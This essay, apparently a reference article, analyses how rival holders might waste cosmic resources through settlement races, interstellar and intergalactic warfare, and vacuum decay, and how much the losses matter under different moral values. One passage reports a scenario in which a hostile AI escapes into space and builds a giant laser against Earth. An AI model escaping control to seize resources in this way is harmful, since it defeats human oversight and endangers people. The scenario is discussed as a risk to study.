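Launching probes faster takes more matter, but only a small part of what lies within reach. The resources inside a sphere grow with the cube of its radius, so a holder that wants 1,000 times as much launch energy needs to harvest a region only ten times as wide. Sandberg considers a Lorentz factor of 100 million, the point at which collisions with light left over from the Big Bang start to create new particles. Reaching it would mean harvesting a region 464 times as wide as a factor of 2 requires. If one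 solar system is enough for a factor of 2, the faster launch would take about 100 million of them, which is one ten-billionth of the lower estimate of 10^18 reachable stars. Probes that carried their own braking fuel would need far more matter, but no known material would survive that speed anyway.

### Rivals who start together

In Sandberg's simplest race, two groups set out from the same place at the same time. The richer group sends a probe of the same mass to each of the poorer group's targets and uses its extra resources to make its probes faster, so it wins every target. The poorer group could send a few very fast probes to the best targets and give up the rest, but the richer group can do the same if it sees this.

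A race in which claims went only to the fastest should waste little, like other very unequal contests, but it would threaten the division of power. A holder that started with slightly more than half of the resources could end up with almost everything that was unclaimed.

The poorer holder is better off if there is a speed limit that both can reach. Extra energy then gives no advantage in speed, and luck decides who arrives first. If every probe has the same chance of being first, the race becomes Tullock's contest with r = 1, in which two equal rivals together spend half the value of the prize. Sandberg compares these probes to lottery tickets, and thinks sending enormous numbers of them would be rational only in a gamble like this one or on a journey that very few would survive.

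Launching straight at a distant target can also be a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group reaches a star 200 light-years away in 240 years, while the poorer group's slower probe would take 361. If the poorer group first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for the long journey, it arrives after 214 years. To win, it must spend at least 7 years gathering resources, but no more than 40. *Eternity in Six Hours* estimated that bringing new resources into use takes about 40 years, which would use up all the time available. In a race over millions of light-years, 40 years would hardly matter. The richer group could also settle the nearby stars first, and then it would win again.

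Over the distances involved in space settlement, a tiny gain in speed makes up for a year's delay, so rivals might all wait until their technology stopped improving. But the richest holder would then win, which gives the others a reason to launch early and in secret. A singleton could also have a reason to hurry if it expected to meet alien civilizations expanding towards it, so haste might still waste some resources in a world without rival holders.

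### Faster ships or more ships

Researchers have argued about the size of the loss on the online forum LessWrong. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, the discussion where he posted the two-galaxy model, Wei Dai held that a settler can burn more resources to get a larger share of space. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted this. As he understood the physics, a very small fraction of resources would launch an enormous number of probes at nearly the highest possible speed, so burning more wouldn't help. He said he had not looked into the question seriously and could be completely wrong. He also expected rivals to find this easy to negotiate about, since he thought strongly locust-like values were unlikely.

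Another commenter agreed with Greenblatt and added that most of the matter lies between the starting point and the farthest reaches. By the time settlers had stopped there and gathered much energy, the frontier would probably have moved far beyond them.

Dai accepted that extra speed eventually stops being useful, but replied that a holder could send more ships instead, including warships and escorts. Dai also questioned whether settlers could fly straight across the universe. If they could not compete beyond, say, ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies, colonies in the middle would still have unclaimed targets within range and a reason to burn their resources to reach them first.

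The number of ships sent seems a stronger reason to expect waste than their speed, because the speed of light limits how fast ships can go, but nothing similar limits how many a holder can build. More ships don't always help, though. If half of all probes fail at random, sending 20 leaves only about one chance in a million that none arrives, so further spares add almost nothing. Very large fleets make sense only if arrival times vary enough for one more ship to win by luck, or if the ships have to fight when they arrive.

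Toby Ord then said he had once thought Hanson was probably right that uncoordinated settlers would squander most of the galaxy's resources, but had lowered his credence to about 30% after spending some time on the question. He pointed out that Hanson's papers are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth. He thought a race for speed was unlikely to waste most of the value, because of diminishing returns, the extra shielding and the difficulty of using up a star quickly. He also doubted that selection would produce locust-like settlers within a galaxy, since probes could probably reach every star in one or two hops. He was less sure about settlement between galaxies, and allowed that holders might waste a great deal by sending more and more ships to fight over each new system.

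Ord's 30% is one person's judgement, and he wrote that there are no strong arguments either way. Even so, a 30% chance of losing most of the galaxy is a large expected loss.

*Relativistic Colonization* gives a more pessimistic estimate, in which a race without coordination would burn a large proportion of all reachable resources, perhaps most. It describes ships that collect matter on the way, copy themselves and carry whole societies that keep improving their engines. Such a fleet could launch 10,000 years after an ordinary probe and still settle most of a large galaxy first, because it would arrive everywhere at once while the ordinary probe spread out from a single star. Each fleet would also expel matter backwards as exhaust, which anyone behind would find hard to use.

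A commenter objected that a ship must either bring everything it collects up to its own speed or slow down to pick it up. The essay's author agreed this would take a huge amount of energy, but thought ships could stop rarely enough to average more than 90% of the speed of light. There is very little to collect between galaxies. At the universe's average density of ordinary matter, a ship would meet only about 4 grams per square metre of its front in a billion light-years. The fuel would therefore have to come from stars and gas clouds in galaxies, so the loss would still depend on how much a ship could burn at each stop.

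### How fast settlers can consume a star

Stars release their energy slowly. The Sun turns about 4 million tons of its mass into light every second. At that rate, converting all of its mass would take 15 trillion years, but the Sun will shine for only about 10 billion years and convert less than 0.1% of its mass in that time.

Settlers who captured all the light of a star like the Sun for 100,000 years, roughly the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, would use 0.001% of the light the star gives off in its lifetime and less than one part in 100 million of its mass. That light would have escaped into space if nobody had been there. A race could therefore use up everything that settlers were able to collect at the time and still leave almost all of the galaxy's resources intact.

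Dai suggested that settlers might convert matter directly into energy by feeding it to small black holes, which physicists expect to give off energy as *Hawking radiation*. Nobody knows whether this would be practical. To use up the Sun in 1,000 years, a holder would need equipment that could survive releasing energy about 15 billion times as fast as the Sun does, roughly the light output of an entire galaxy.

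A settler who cares only about speed has a limited time to burn anything before launch. Sandberg considers 326 million light-years, about the width of the large voids between groups of galaxies, a reasonable distance between stops. Over that distance, a probe with a Lorentz factor of 10 would arrive about 1.6 million years after a beam of light. A settler who waited longer than that to launch would arrive later than by launching such a probe at once, however fast the later probe was. If the probe could already reach a factor of 100, the limit would be about 16,000 years. Even in 1.6 million years, a star like the Sun converts only about one ten-millionth of its mass into light. A race for speed would therefore leave nearly everything unburned, unless settlers had a much quicker way to consume stars.

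A race to send more ships doesn't have the same deadline. A colony could keep burning its star to send reinforcements for as long as they might affect who won.

Using resources early can be wasteful even if they are put to good use. A computer needs less energy for each step when its surroundings are colder, and the universe is still cooling. Sandberg, citing his earlier work with Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, says that using resources too soon could reduce what they achieve by a factor of 10^30. He therefore warns that much could be wasted if holders lose contact with one another before agreeing on good rules.

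### How many hops settlers need

If settlers can fly directly to every target, they need to burn only resources from around their starting point. Stopping on the way lets them burn more, and settlers travelling between galaxies may have good reason to stop, because the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe. Sandberg reports calculations by Armstrong in which probes launched at half the speed of light can reach about 4 billion light-years. If they stop every billion years to launch again, they can reach 7.5 billion light-years, which gives them access to more than six times the volume. Stops add less range for probes already travelling near the speed of light.

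Stopping need not be wasteful, since only one probe and a few spares have to continue from each stop. But each stop adds a generation of settlers, and over enough generations the selection for the fastest settlers that Hanson describes could take effect.

This reference's own calculation gives an upper limit on the loss from stopping. Suppose that resources are evenly spread through a sphere and that settlers cross it in N equal hops. After each hop they burn everything in the shell they have just reached, in order to make the next one. They spare the last shell because there is nothing beyond it to claim. The burned region is then a smaller sphere with (N − 1)/N of the full radius, so the fraction that survives is:

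1 − ((N − 1)/N)³

The last column shows what survives if settlers can burn only 1% of each shell before moving on:

| Hops | Survives if they burn everything | Survives if they burn 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 27% | 99.3% |
| 47 | 6% | 99.1% |
| 100 | 3% | 99.0% |

The 47-hop row is for stops 326 million light-years apart, out to about 15 billion light-years, the limit Sandberg gives for travel at the speed of light.

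A settlement race would use up nearly all the resources only if settlers make many hops and can burn most of what they find at each stop while it can still help them. If they can reach nearly everything in one or two hops, most of it survives even if they burn all they can. If they need 100 hops but stars take too long to consume, the race destroys at most a small part of each shell it passes through.

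## Whether claimed territory in space can be held

A race for unclaimed space ends when everything within reach has an owner, but the waste may continue, depending on how hard it is to take territory from its owner. If conquest uses up more resources than it gains, holders can stop competing and put nearly all their resources to productive use. Otherwise, each holder has to keep arming for as long as it has neighbours.

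Conditions are *defence-dominant* when taking a territory requires far more resources than holding it. In Tullock's contest, an advantage for the occupier discourages both sides from spending. With r = 1, if the occupier would win 99% of the time when both sides spend equally, together they spend only about 2% of the territory's value, compared with 50% if neither had an advantage.

### War between galaxies

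The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that defenders would have a strong advantage in a war between galaxies. Millidge, who is not a physicist, imagines the Milky Way at war with Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side controls its whole galaxy and has reached the limits of technology, and nothing travels faster than light.

A laser beam gives no warning, because no signal can travel faster than light. Millidge estimates that the stars of one galaxy could power beams totalling 10^35 watts, enough to destroy a planet almost at once. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably over that time, while a habitat with an engine can change course. Ignoring gravity, a habitat that changed its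 speed by 1 kilometre per second at the start of those 5 million years could end up 17 light-years from where the attacker expected it. If the attacker widened the beam to cover every place the habitat could be, the beam would be about a thousandth as bright as sunlight on Earth.

Projectiles travelling near the speed of light can steer towards a moving target, but they arrive after the light from their own launch. The defender's warning is the difference between the two travel times:

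| Projectile's speed, as a share of light speed | Launched 2.5 million light-years away | Launched 4 light-years away | Launched 1 light-hour away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 280,000 years | 5 months | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 25,000 years | 15 days | 36 seconds |
| 99.995% | 125 years | 1.8 hours | 0.2 seconds |

These are upper limits, since the defender may not notice the launch. A projectile at the fastest speed needs more than 75 times as much energy per kilogram as one at the slowest, and dust is more dangerous to it. The defender can deflect a projectile instead of destroying it. Space is so empty that a small push will make it miss everything, as long as the push is strong enough to overcome the projectile's own steering.

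An invasion fleet is the only one of these weapons that could capture a galaxy, and Millidge considers it the weakest. The ships would have to brake, which would make them visible for thousands of years whether they burned fuel or slowed by dragging against the thin gas in space. They would then face an enemy with all its industry nearby, while their own supplies were millions of years away.

Millidge therefore expects an attacker to spend more than it could gain if the defender has prepared. To prepare, the defender would move most of its people and machines away from stars into billions of habitats on irregular orbits, and watch the space around the galaxy. A civilization that still lived around its stars could lose nearly everything in a surprise attack. Millidge also allows that an attacker might fight at a loss out of hatred.

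Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discussed the essay in a video recorded in March 2026. He adds that a defender should hide enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, and must destroy any self-copying machines that slip into its galaxy before they build an army there. An attacker with a specific grievance might get what it wanted with fewer resources by negotiating. Even a machine whose only goal was making paperclips would make more of them by staying at home than by invading its neighbours. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so rivals would waste few resources after the settlement phase.

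### Problems with the physics

An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several errors in Millidge's essay but thinks the conclusion probably survives. The most serious concerns how far a laser beam spreads. Millidge suggests mirrors thousands of kilometres across. From a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide, visible light would spread over a circle about 29 million kilometres wide by the time it reached the next galaxy. To hit a spot a few hundred kilometres across, the attacker would need a mirror roughly 50 million kilometres wide, about a third of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. (The critique asks for a mirror thousands of times larger still, but its own formula gives this figure.)

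This error matters less than it seems, because poor focus gives little protection to a civilization that stays near its star. If the attacker could still send 10^35 watts, the wider beam would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about three hours. It would also strike the Moon and anything else within about 14 million kilometres.

The critique also objects that an attacker could not coordinate lasers across a galaxy during a battle, because signals would take too long to cross it. This delay would prevent quick changes of target, but the attacker could set a firing schedule long in advance. Millidge's suggestion of hiding behind a black hole looks weaker, because a black hole bends passing light inwards and could focus a beam on whatever was sheltering there.

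Deflecting a projectile would also take more energy than Millidge implies. In the critique's example, a million-ton projectile travelling at 90% of light speed is 4,000 seconds from impact. To make it miss by 100 kilometres, the defender has to change its sideways speed by 25 metres per second, which the critique says would take about 10^20 joules. But launching the projectile takes about 10^26 joules, so the defender still uses only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

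A harder objection is that the two sides may not be equal. One holder might control many galaxies, or have a billion years' head start over a civilization that had just begun to settle its own. Technology could also overturn the analysis if it hid projectiles, so that defenders had no warning, or allowed faster-than-light travel, so that distance no longer protected them.

*Colder Wars*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues, against Millidge, that mutual deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. This seems most plausible while each side lives on a few planets that a surprise attack could destroy. Once a civilization has spread out, a first strike can no longer destroy it, so attackers have less to gain. But an older civilization that expected this would have a reason to attack a younger neighbour before it spread.

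### What a secure border costs

Stars are much closer together than galaxies are. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a war between two stars that each have a *Dyson swarm*, a huge number of orbiting solar collectors. Stone guesses that an attacker would have to use about five times as many resources as the defender, and possibly 20 times as many. A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give the defender early warning of the rest, and the defender could rebuild its collectors close to home. An attacker 100 light-years away would have to wait another century after its weapons arrived to see whether they had worked. It would also have to occupy the system before the defender's ships returned from hiding places outside it.

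If an attacker must spend five times as much as the defender to win, a defender that can spend a fifth of what its territory is worth makes conquest unprofitable, however rich the attacker is, because the attacker would have to spend at least as much as it could gain. At 20 to one, a twentieth is enough. If defenders had to spend these amounts permanently, they would lose 20% or 5% of their resources without any fighting, compared with the 2.5% of output that countries now spend on their armed forces. With enough warning, defenders could hold most of the required amount in reserve and use it for other things if no attack came. But a laser could destroy an unprotected system without warning, so Stone expects every system to need constant surveillance and a permanent cloud of debris.

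New settlements would be much easier to take. Stone thinks attackers would have the advantage for roughly the first 20 years, before the settlers had built even a simple swarm. A holder that arrived a few years late could fight for the system instead of moving on. Holders would therefore have a reason to send warships with their settlers, and the frontier phase would end some time after the last arrival.

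### Destroying the prize

A defender that cannot hold its territory may still be able to ruin it. Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 units of resources to an attacker, and conquering it would use up 30. The attacker gains 70 if it captures the galaxy intact. If the defender can destroy more than 70% of the galaxy's value before losing it, the attacker would do better not to attack. This *scorched-earth* threat could deter conquest even where attack takes fewer resources than defence.

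A defender's threat to destroy its galaxy is believable if the defender expects to lose everything anyway. It is less believable if the conqueror would spare the defender's people or use the galaxy in a way the defender partly approved of. A defender could leave the decision to machines that could not cancel the destruction, but then a false alarm might destroy the galaxy.

A defender may also find it hard to destroy its resources before an attacker takes them. Stars release their energy too slowly for the defender to burn them up as the enemy approached. If it wrecked its own collectors and habitats, the attacker would only have to rebuild them. To destroy the stars themselves, the defender might have to make them explode or collapse into black holes, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

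Scorched earth also fails against an attacker that does not want the resources. One that hates the defender's civilization would be glad to see it destroy itself. During the frontier phase, while there is still more space to claim, a locust-like attacker might want a galaxy as fuel, so the threat could have some effect. After that, it has no use for the galaxy, so it loses nothing if the defender burns it.

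The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who gave defence dominance a chance of about 80% defined it as the first arrival being able to protect resources easily from attackers who want them. Much like Millidge, the commenter reasoned that reaching distant places in time takes a lot of resources, so the first arrival needs to use only a small fraction of its own on defence. The commenter's main doubt was that the most efficient structures might be too large to dodge attacks, so holders would have to choose between structures that were easy to hit and others that wasted energy.

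The commenter's 80% is a personal judgement, as is their figure of about 20% for the expected loss to unrestrained locust-like holders. Carlsmith said in the talk that he is surprised how confident people often tell him they are that space warfare favours defence. He thinks that if they are wrong, other holders might have to keep arming against locust-like rivals that enjoy building weapons and would never agree to stop.

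### Disasters that any holder could start

Strong borders would not protect territory from *vacuum decay*, in which a bubble of more stable space expands at the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. Physicists think that empty space may not be in its most stable state. If it is not, a sufficiently violent event could start the decay. Someone could use it as a weapon without aiming at anything or defeating anyone, or could start it by accident.

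The danger grows with the number of holders that can act independently. If each has a probability p of ever starting such a disaster, the chance that at least one of n holders does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a million, the results are:

| Independent holders | Chance that at least one starts the disaster |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | more than 99.99% |

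Stone applies this argument to a billion settled star systems and concludes that disaster would be almost certain. That is right only if the systems decide independently. If they all follow the same safety rules, they act more like one holder than a billion, though a mistake in those rules would affect them all. Separate holders might also agree that some experiments are too dangerous, but a single holder could still cause disaster if it misjudged an experiment or thought the universe was better off destroyed.

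Nobody knows whether anyone could cause vacuum decay. The commenter who favoured defence dominance put the chance that something like it is possible at 40%, based on what well-informed people had said. Stone is about 60% sure that some galaxy-wide dangers are real and would become inevitable if settlement were uncoordinated. Stone's list of such dangers also includes self-copying weapons, which holders might be able to stop.

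If vacuum decay had a 40% chance of being possible, and having enough independent holders made it nearly certain to happen if it were possible, the expected loss would be close to 40%, twice the commenter's figure for locust-like rivals. Another comment on Carlsmith's talk rated the two dangers as roughly comparable unless somebody takes serious precautions, which would have to work everywhere because even an agent with few resources might be able to destroy everything. Holders cannot protect themselves from vacuum decay by defending their own territory. The expansion of space would eventually carry distant galaxies out of one another's reach, but only after many billions of years.

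### The solar system comes first

Defenders inside the solar system have little of the distance or warning that would protect a galaxy. Light from the Sun reaches the Earth in eight minutes, and most of what people value is on one planet with a predictable orbit. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that advances in military technology, moving equipment through space and tracking objects already favour attackers and make conflict more likely.

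Stone divides the competition for the future into three stages, in which holders compete for control of the Earth, then the Sun's energy, and then the galaxy. Stone estimates that the first stage has about 70% of the influence over the long-term future, the second about 30%, and the third almost none. A Dyson swarm is the main prize of the second stage. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about 20 billion times as much power as people use today.

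A swarm can grow very quickly because its collectors power the machines that build more collectors. In one of Stone's examples, a swarm started with $500 million is 80 times as large four years later, so a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. In another, a small head start leaves the first builder with about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years. At Stone's ratio for wars between stars, that is just enough to overwhelm a defender, and the ratio probably favours the defender less at such short range. The leader could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rival's collectors.

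Stone is only about 20% sure that a mining company could conceal the early stages, and doesn't think it could do so for long. Commenters doubted that a large gap would open. One argued that any power able to build a swarm would already be racing to expand its industry and would not let a rival start a year earlier. Another thought that growth on Earth might settle the matter before anyone needed to go into space. A third thought the necessary factories were so far beyond current technology that nobody could develop them in secret.

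Access to space may matter sooner than the swarm does. In a November 2026 podcast by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the country could then keep its rivals out of space. Orbiting interceptors that can destroy a climbing missile, such as those planned for the US missile shield Golden Dome, could probably also destroy a rival's rocket.

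Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Parrack and Davidson also discussed whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence, since a country whose interceptors could stop most missiles would have less to fear from retaliation. Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but refrain from using it. Rivals would then depend on American goodwill, which could change with a new government.

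A holder that chose to stay out of space could also be vulnerable to one that didn't. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* warns that a hostile AI could escape into space, gather resources there and build a giant laser, while the AI systems defending Earth were not allowed to follow. One reply was that a projectile from Earth could wreck such a laser using far fewer resources than it took to build. If so, Earth would have the advantage early on, but not once the AI in space had far more energy.

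Whether many holders survive this stage probably depends on what they do while the leader still needs Earth. During that time, rivals' weapons can reach the leader's launch sites, factories and people, and its interceptors may not stop every nuclear missile. This gives the leader a strong reason to share, but that reason weakens once its industry in space can grow without supplies from Earth. Rivals that foresee this face a commitment problem and may prefer to fight at once. An agreement to divide the solar system would therefore have to come early and be hard to break later. Parrack and Davidson also discussed how the prospect of a space race could shape a bargain between the United States and China even if the race never happened.

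If one holder won the solar system, its rule might not last in the galaxies it settled. Colonies millions of light-years away would be as hard to reconquer as any other territory at that distance, so those that stopped obeying could become independent holders. The founder could prevent this only by sending settlers designed to stay loyal.

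## How much lost resources matter on different values

If rivals used up half of the cosmic endowment, about 10 billion galaxies would be left. Depending on their values, some holders would lose half of everything they cared about, while others would lose very little that mattered to them.

On *linear values*, twice the resources are always twice as good. A total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible wherever it occurs, has roughly linear values, as does an AI system that wants as many paperclips as possible. Someone with *satiable values*, such as a person who wants a long and happy life, a thriving family and a healthy Earth, can get almost everything they want from a small share of the available resources.

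Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine humans sharing a future with *super-beneficiaries*, digital minds that get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. Suppose humans receive 0.01% of everything and the super-beneficiaries receive the rest. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may also be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything.

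They point to the enormous wealth that digital minds would create but don't derive the 90% figure. The size of the human share makes that figure easier to believe. At the lower estimate of 10^18 reachable stars, 0.01% is 100 trillion stars, or about 12,000 for each person now alive.

The table below is this report's own illustration of how much value is lost when part of the endowment is lost. The satiable values reach 90% of their maximum with 0.01% of resources. On the square-root values, which fall between satiable and linear values, four times the resources are twice as good.

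| Values | Half the endowment lost | 99% lost | 99.99% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| Square root | 29% | 90% | 99% |
| Satiable | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

These figures treat all galaxies as interchangeable, which satiable holders may not do. Someone who cares mainly about the people on Earth loses almost everything in a war that kills them, even if distant colonies later settle the whole endowment. A total utilitarian would count those deaths too, but as a tiny part of all the value at stake. Satiable holders therefore have much more to fear from a war at home than from a wasteful race for distant galaxies.

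### How common satiable values are

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse doubt that many plausible moral views are satiable. Their essay "No Easy Eutopia", part of MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), asks what it would take to reach a future at least half as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. On linear values, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would produce one 20-billionth of the possible value.

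A moral view can set an upper limit on value and still be nearly linear in practice. If the limit applies to the whole universe, most of which is out of reach and may contain many other civilizations, whatever humanity adds is a tiny part of the total. Suppose value is the square root of everything good in the universe, and other civilizations have already produced a million times as much as humanity could. Losing half of humanity's contribution removes almost exactly half of the value it would have added. A view is satiable only if it puts a low limit on the *difference* humanity makes.

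A view that limits how much good things can count for may still be hard to satisfy if it adds up good and bad things separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a civilization covering 10^22 stars could miss the halfway mark on such a view by using one star's worth of resources for bad things. Someone with this view would hardly mind losing half the galaxies, but would mind a great deal if fighting caused even one star system's worth of suffering.

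The remaining views subtract the bad from the good and then apply a low limit to the result. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these views have strange implications. For example, if good and bad cancelled out exactly across millions of galaxies, adding one utopian solar system would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one.

Their arguments concern which moral views are plausible, but the losses to holders depend on what the holders want. Many people today seem to have satiable values, but that could change as they grow richer. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example of a person who values basics such as food and shelter at the square root of the dollars they spend on them, and simulations of themselves at 0.025 per dollar. An extra dollar spent on basics is worth more to this person until they have spent $400 on them, after which every further dollar goes to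 simulations. They would look satiable with $300, but with $10,000 they would spend 96% of it on simulations, which they value linearly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that reflection with the help of superintelligent AI might lead more people to adopt linear values. But even people with linear values may get diminishing returns from resources in practice. For instance, a total utilitarian who used resources to look for a way to create infinite value would try the most promising approaches first, and each later one would add less.

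### Divided power or a lottery for sole power

Bostrom and colleagues observe that most people would refuse to gamble with control over their own lives. This observation can be extended to include waste. The comparison below is this reference's own illustration, and it leaves out any trade between holders.

Suppose a holder has a share s of all power, and rivalry wastes a fraction d of all resources. If power stays divided, the holder ends up with s(1 − d) of the resources. The alternative is a lottery for sole power, in which the holder has probability s of controlling all the resources, with none wasted, and otherwise gets nothing.

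For a holder with linear values and a share s of the power, divided power is worth s(1 − d), where d is the fraction of resources wasted. The lottery is worth s on average, so any waste makes it the better option. With 1% of the power and half of the resources wasted, divided power is worth 0.005 and the lottery 0.01. The lottery is still better if the holder values some of what the others do with their shares, because waste reduces the value of every share in the same proportion.

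If value is the square root of resources, divided power is worth √0.005, or about 0.07, to the same holder. The lottery is still worth 0.01, because it offers a 1% chance of a future worth 1. The two are equal when √(s(1 − d)) = s, which gives d = 1 − s. This holder would prefer divided power unless rivalry wasted more than 99% of all resources.

Values don't have to be far from linear for this to matter. If the value of resources R is R^a, the break-even waste is 1 − s^((1 − a)/a):

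| Value of resources | Holder with 50% of power | Holder with 1% | Holder with one millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (linear) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| R^0.9 | 7% | 40% | 78% |
| R^0.75 | 21% | 78% | 99% |
| R^0.5 (square root) | 50% | 99% | 99.9999% |

Small holders can tolerate the most waste because they would almost certainly lose the lottery. But waste may also rise with the number of holders. In the contest model with r = 1, when n equal rivals fight over everything they produce, they waste (n − 1)/n of their resources. At that level of waste, a holder with square-root values would be indifferent between the contest and the lottery.

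In Dai's two-galaxy race, the loss is always less than half, so a holder with square-root values would always prefer to keep power divided. With 100 holders the loss is 49.5%, which exceeds 40%, the most that a holder whose values follow R^0.9 would accept.

### Whether the lottery is fair

A holder's chance p of gaining sole power may differ from its share s of power. A holder with linear values is indifferent between divided power and a contest for sole power when divided power wastes a fraction 1 − p/s of resources. A holder with 10% of the power but only a 5% chance of winning would accept up to 50% waste to keep power divided. One with 10% of the power and a 20% chance would prefer the contest even if divided power wasted nothing. The strongest holder's chance may well exceed its share, as the richer group's does in Sandberg's race, where it wins every target.

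People with good values are more likely to lose out from this difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect people with the correct moral view to do better in a contest of force. Such people may do worse if the struggle favours the ruthless, as *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues.

The struggle itself could also waste resources. If it destroyed half of the endowment, the lottery would be no better for a holder with linear values than a divided future that wasted half. A binding treaty that divided the endowment without waste would give that holder its share s for certain, so it would have no reason to prefer the lottery unless its chance of winning exceeded s.

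MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a choice between a guaranteed good society that never leaves the solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. On linear values the gamble is far better, because on average it is worth about 180,000 galaxies put to the best possible use. Many people would take this as a reason to doubt linear values. Some people with linear values might accept the ranking and still think it wrong to take the gamble.

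Suppose a holder thinks linear and square-root values are equally likely to be correct, and counts a perfect use of the whole endowment as 1 on both. If it has 1% of the power and half of everything is wasted, divided power is worth about 0.038 on average and the lottery 0.01. This assumes the stakes are equal on both views. If they are more than about 12 times higher on the linear view, the lottery is worth more.

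MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the assumption of equal stakes, which has an implication they find absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best possible future always counts as 1, that discovery should have cut the weight of linear views, in choices of a fixed size, to less than a billionth of what it had been.

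In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, the better option depends heavily on the method used to compare what is at stake on different moral views. A cautious option offers a 90% chance of a good society in one solar system, and a 5% chance each of a near-best future and extinction. A bolder option offers a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The cautious option wins easily if all views are treated as having the same amount at stake between extinction and the best future. The bolder option wins clearly under a method that compares views two at a time and gives more weight to those with no upper limit on value. They lean towards giving those views more weight, but don't draw a firm conclusion.

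Dai (2014), in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small*, suggests a reason to give linear views less weight. He uses Bostrom and Ord's idea of a *moral parliament*, in which delegates for different moral theories bargain over what to do. If the delegates did not yet know how large their universe was, those with linear values would trade votes in small universes for votes in large ones, where they had more to gain. If our universe then turned out to be small, delegates with satiable values would hold most of the votes. In his later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai concedes that a total utilitarian may not accept a deal that nobody made.

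### Who ends up with the resources

The comparison so far assumes that holders keep their original shares, but a race could change those shares. A satiable holder has little use for another million galaxies, so it may not compete for them.

Suppose two equally capable holders compete for distant galaxies in Tullock's contest with r = 1. One has linear values, and the other has satiable values and would give up only a tenth as much to win the same galaxies. The holder with linear values then wins 91% of them. Together the two spend about 9% of what the galaxies are worth to that holder, compared with 50% if both had wanted them equally. The rival's weaker interest prevents most of the waste, but one holder ends up controlling most of the future even though power was evenly divided at the start.

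The satiable holder could do better by selling its claims before the race begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a deal in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. Suppose each side starts with half of the Milky Way and half of the other 20 billion galaxies. The common-sense side gives up 10 billion galaxies it has little use for and gets the other half of the Milky Way, the galaxy it cares about. It is better off by its own values, even though its share of all resources falls from a half to one part in 20 billion. The utilitarians give up half a galaxy and nearly double what they have.

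Differences in patience or attitudes to risk could lead to similar deals. For example, aliens may already have settled a distant galaxy. A holder with linear values would accept that risk for a large enough expected gain, while one with diminishing returns would prefer a certain gain near Earth. Forethought therefore expects holders with diminishing returns to trade away most of their resources. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, likewise suggest that total views might have most of their influence over faraway galaxies in the distant future, since on those views it doesn't matter where or when good things happen.

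Once a claim has been sold, the seller has no reason to race for it. But if several holders with linear values remain, they may still race one another. The sale also gives more of the galaxies to holders who lose value in proportion to the resources lost, so any waste matters more to the owners.

A seller might regret the deal because it leaves them less secure. A holder with one galaxy, whose neighbour has 20 billion, is safe only if defence has a strong advantage over attack or the neighbour cannot break its promises. Otherwise, even a holder with no other use for distant galaxies has a reason to keep some of them, or at least to keep them from its rivals.

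Sellers might also change their minds. The person in Forethought's example would sell a galaxy cheaply while short of food and want it back once rich. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the same bargaining procedure can give very different results depending on when people use it. An early deal would bind people who had not yet thought much about galaxies, as well as their descendants. A right to buy some of the claims back would help, but it would lower the price sellers get.

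Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest that everyone alive should have at least one quadrillionth of all accessible resources. For today's population, that adds up to about 0.0008% of the total. They also see a weaker case for giving existing humanity a much larger share, such as 10%.

Whether the shift towards linear values would be good depends on which linear values the buyers have. MacAskill and Moorhouse think altruists are unusually likely to have them. They roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the right kind, so would about one in 100 people with linear values. The other 99 might want simulations of themselves, monuments to their religion or growth for its own sake. On linear values, the best use of a galaxy may be far better than almost any other, so someone who cared about that use could lose more if resources were sold to the wrong buyer than if a race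 wasted half of them.

### When resources are worth more together

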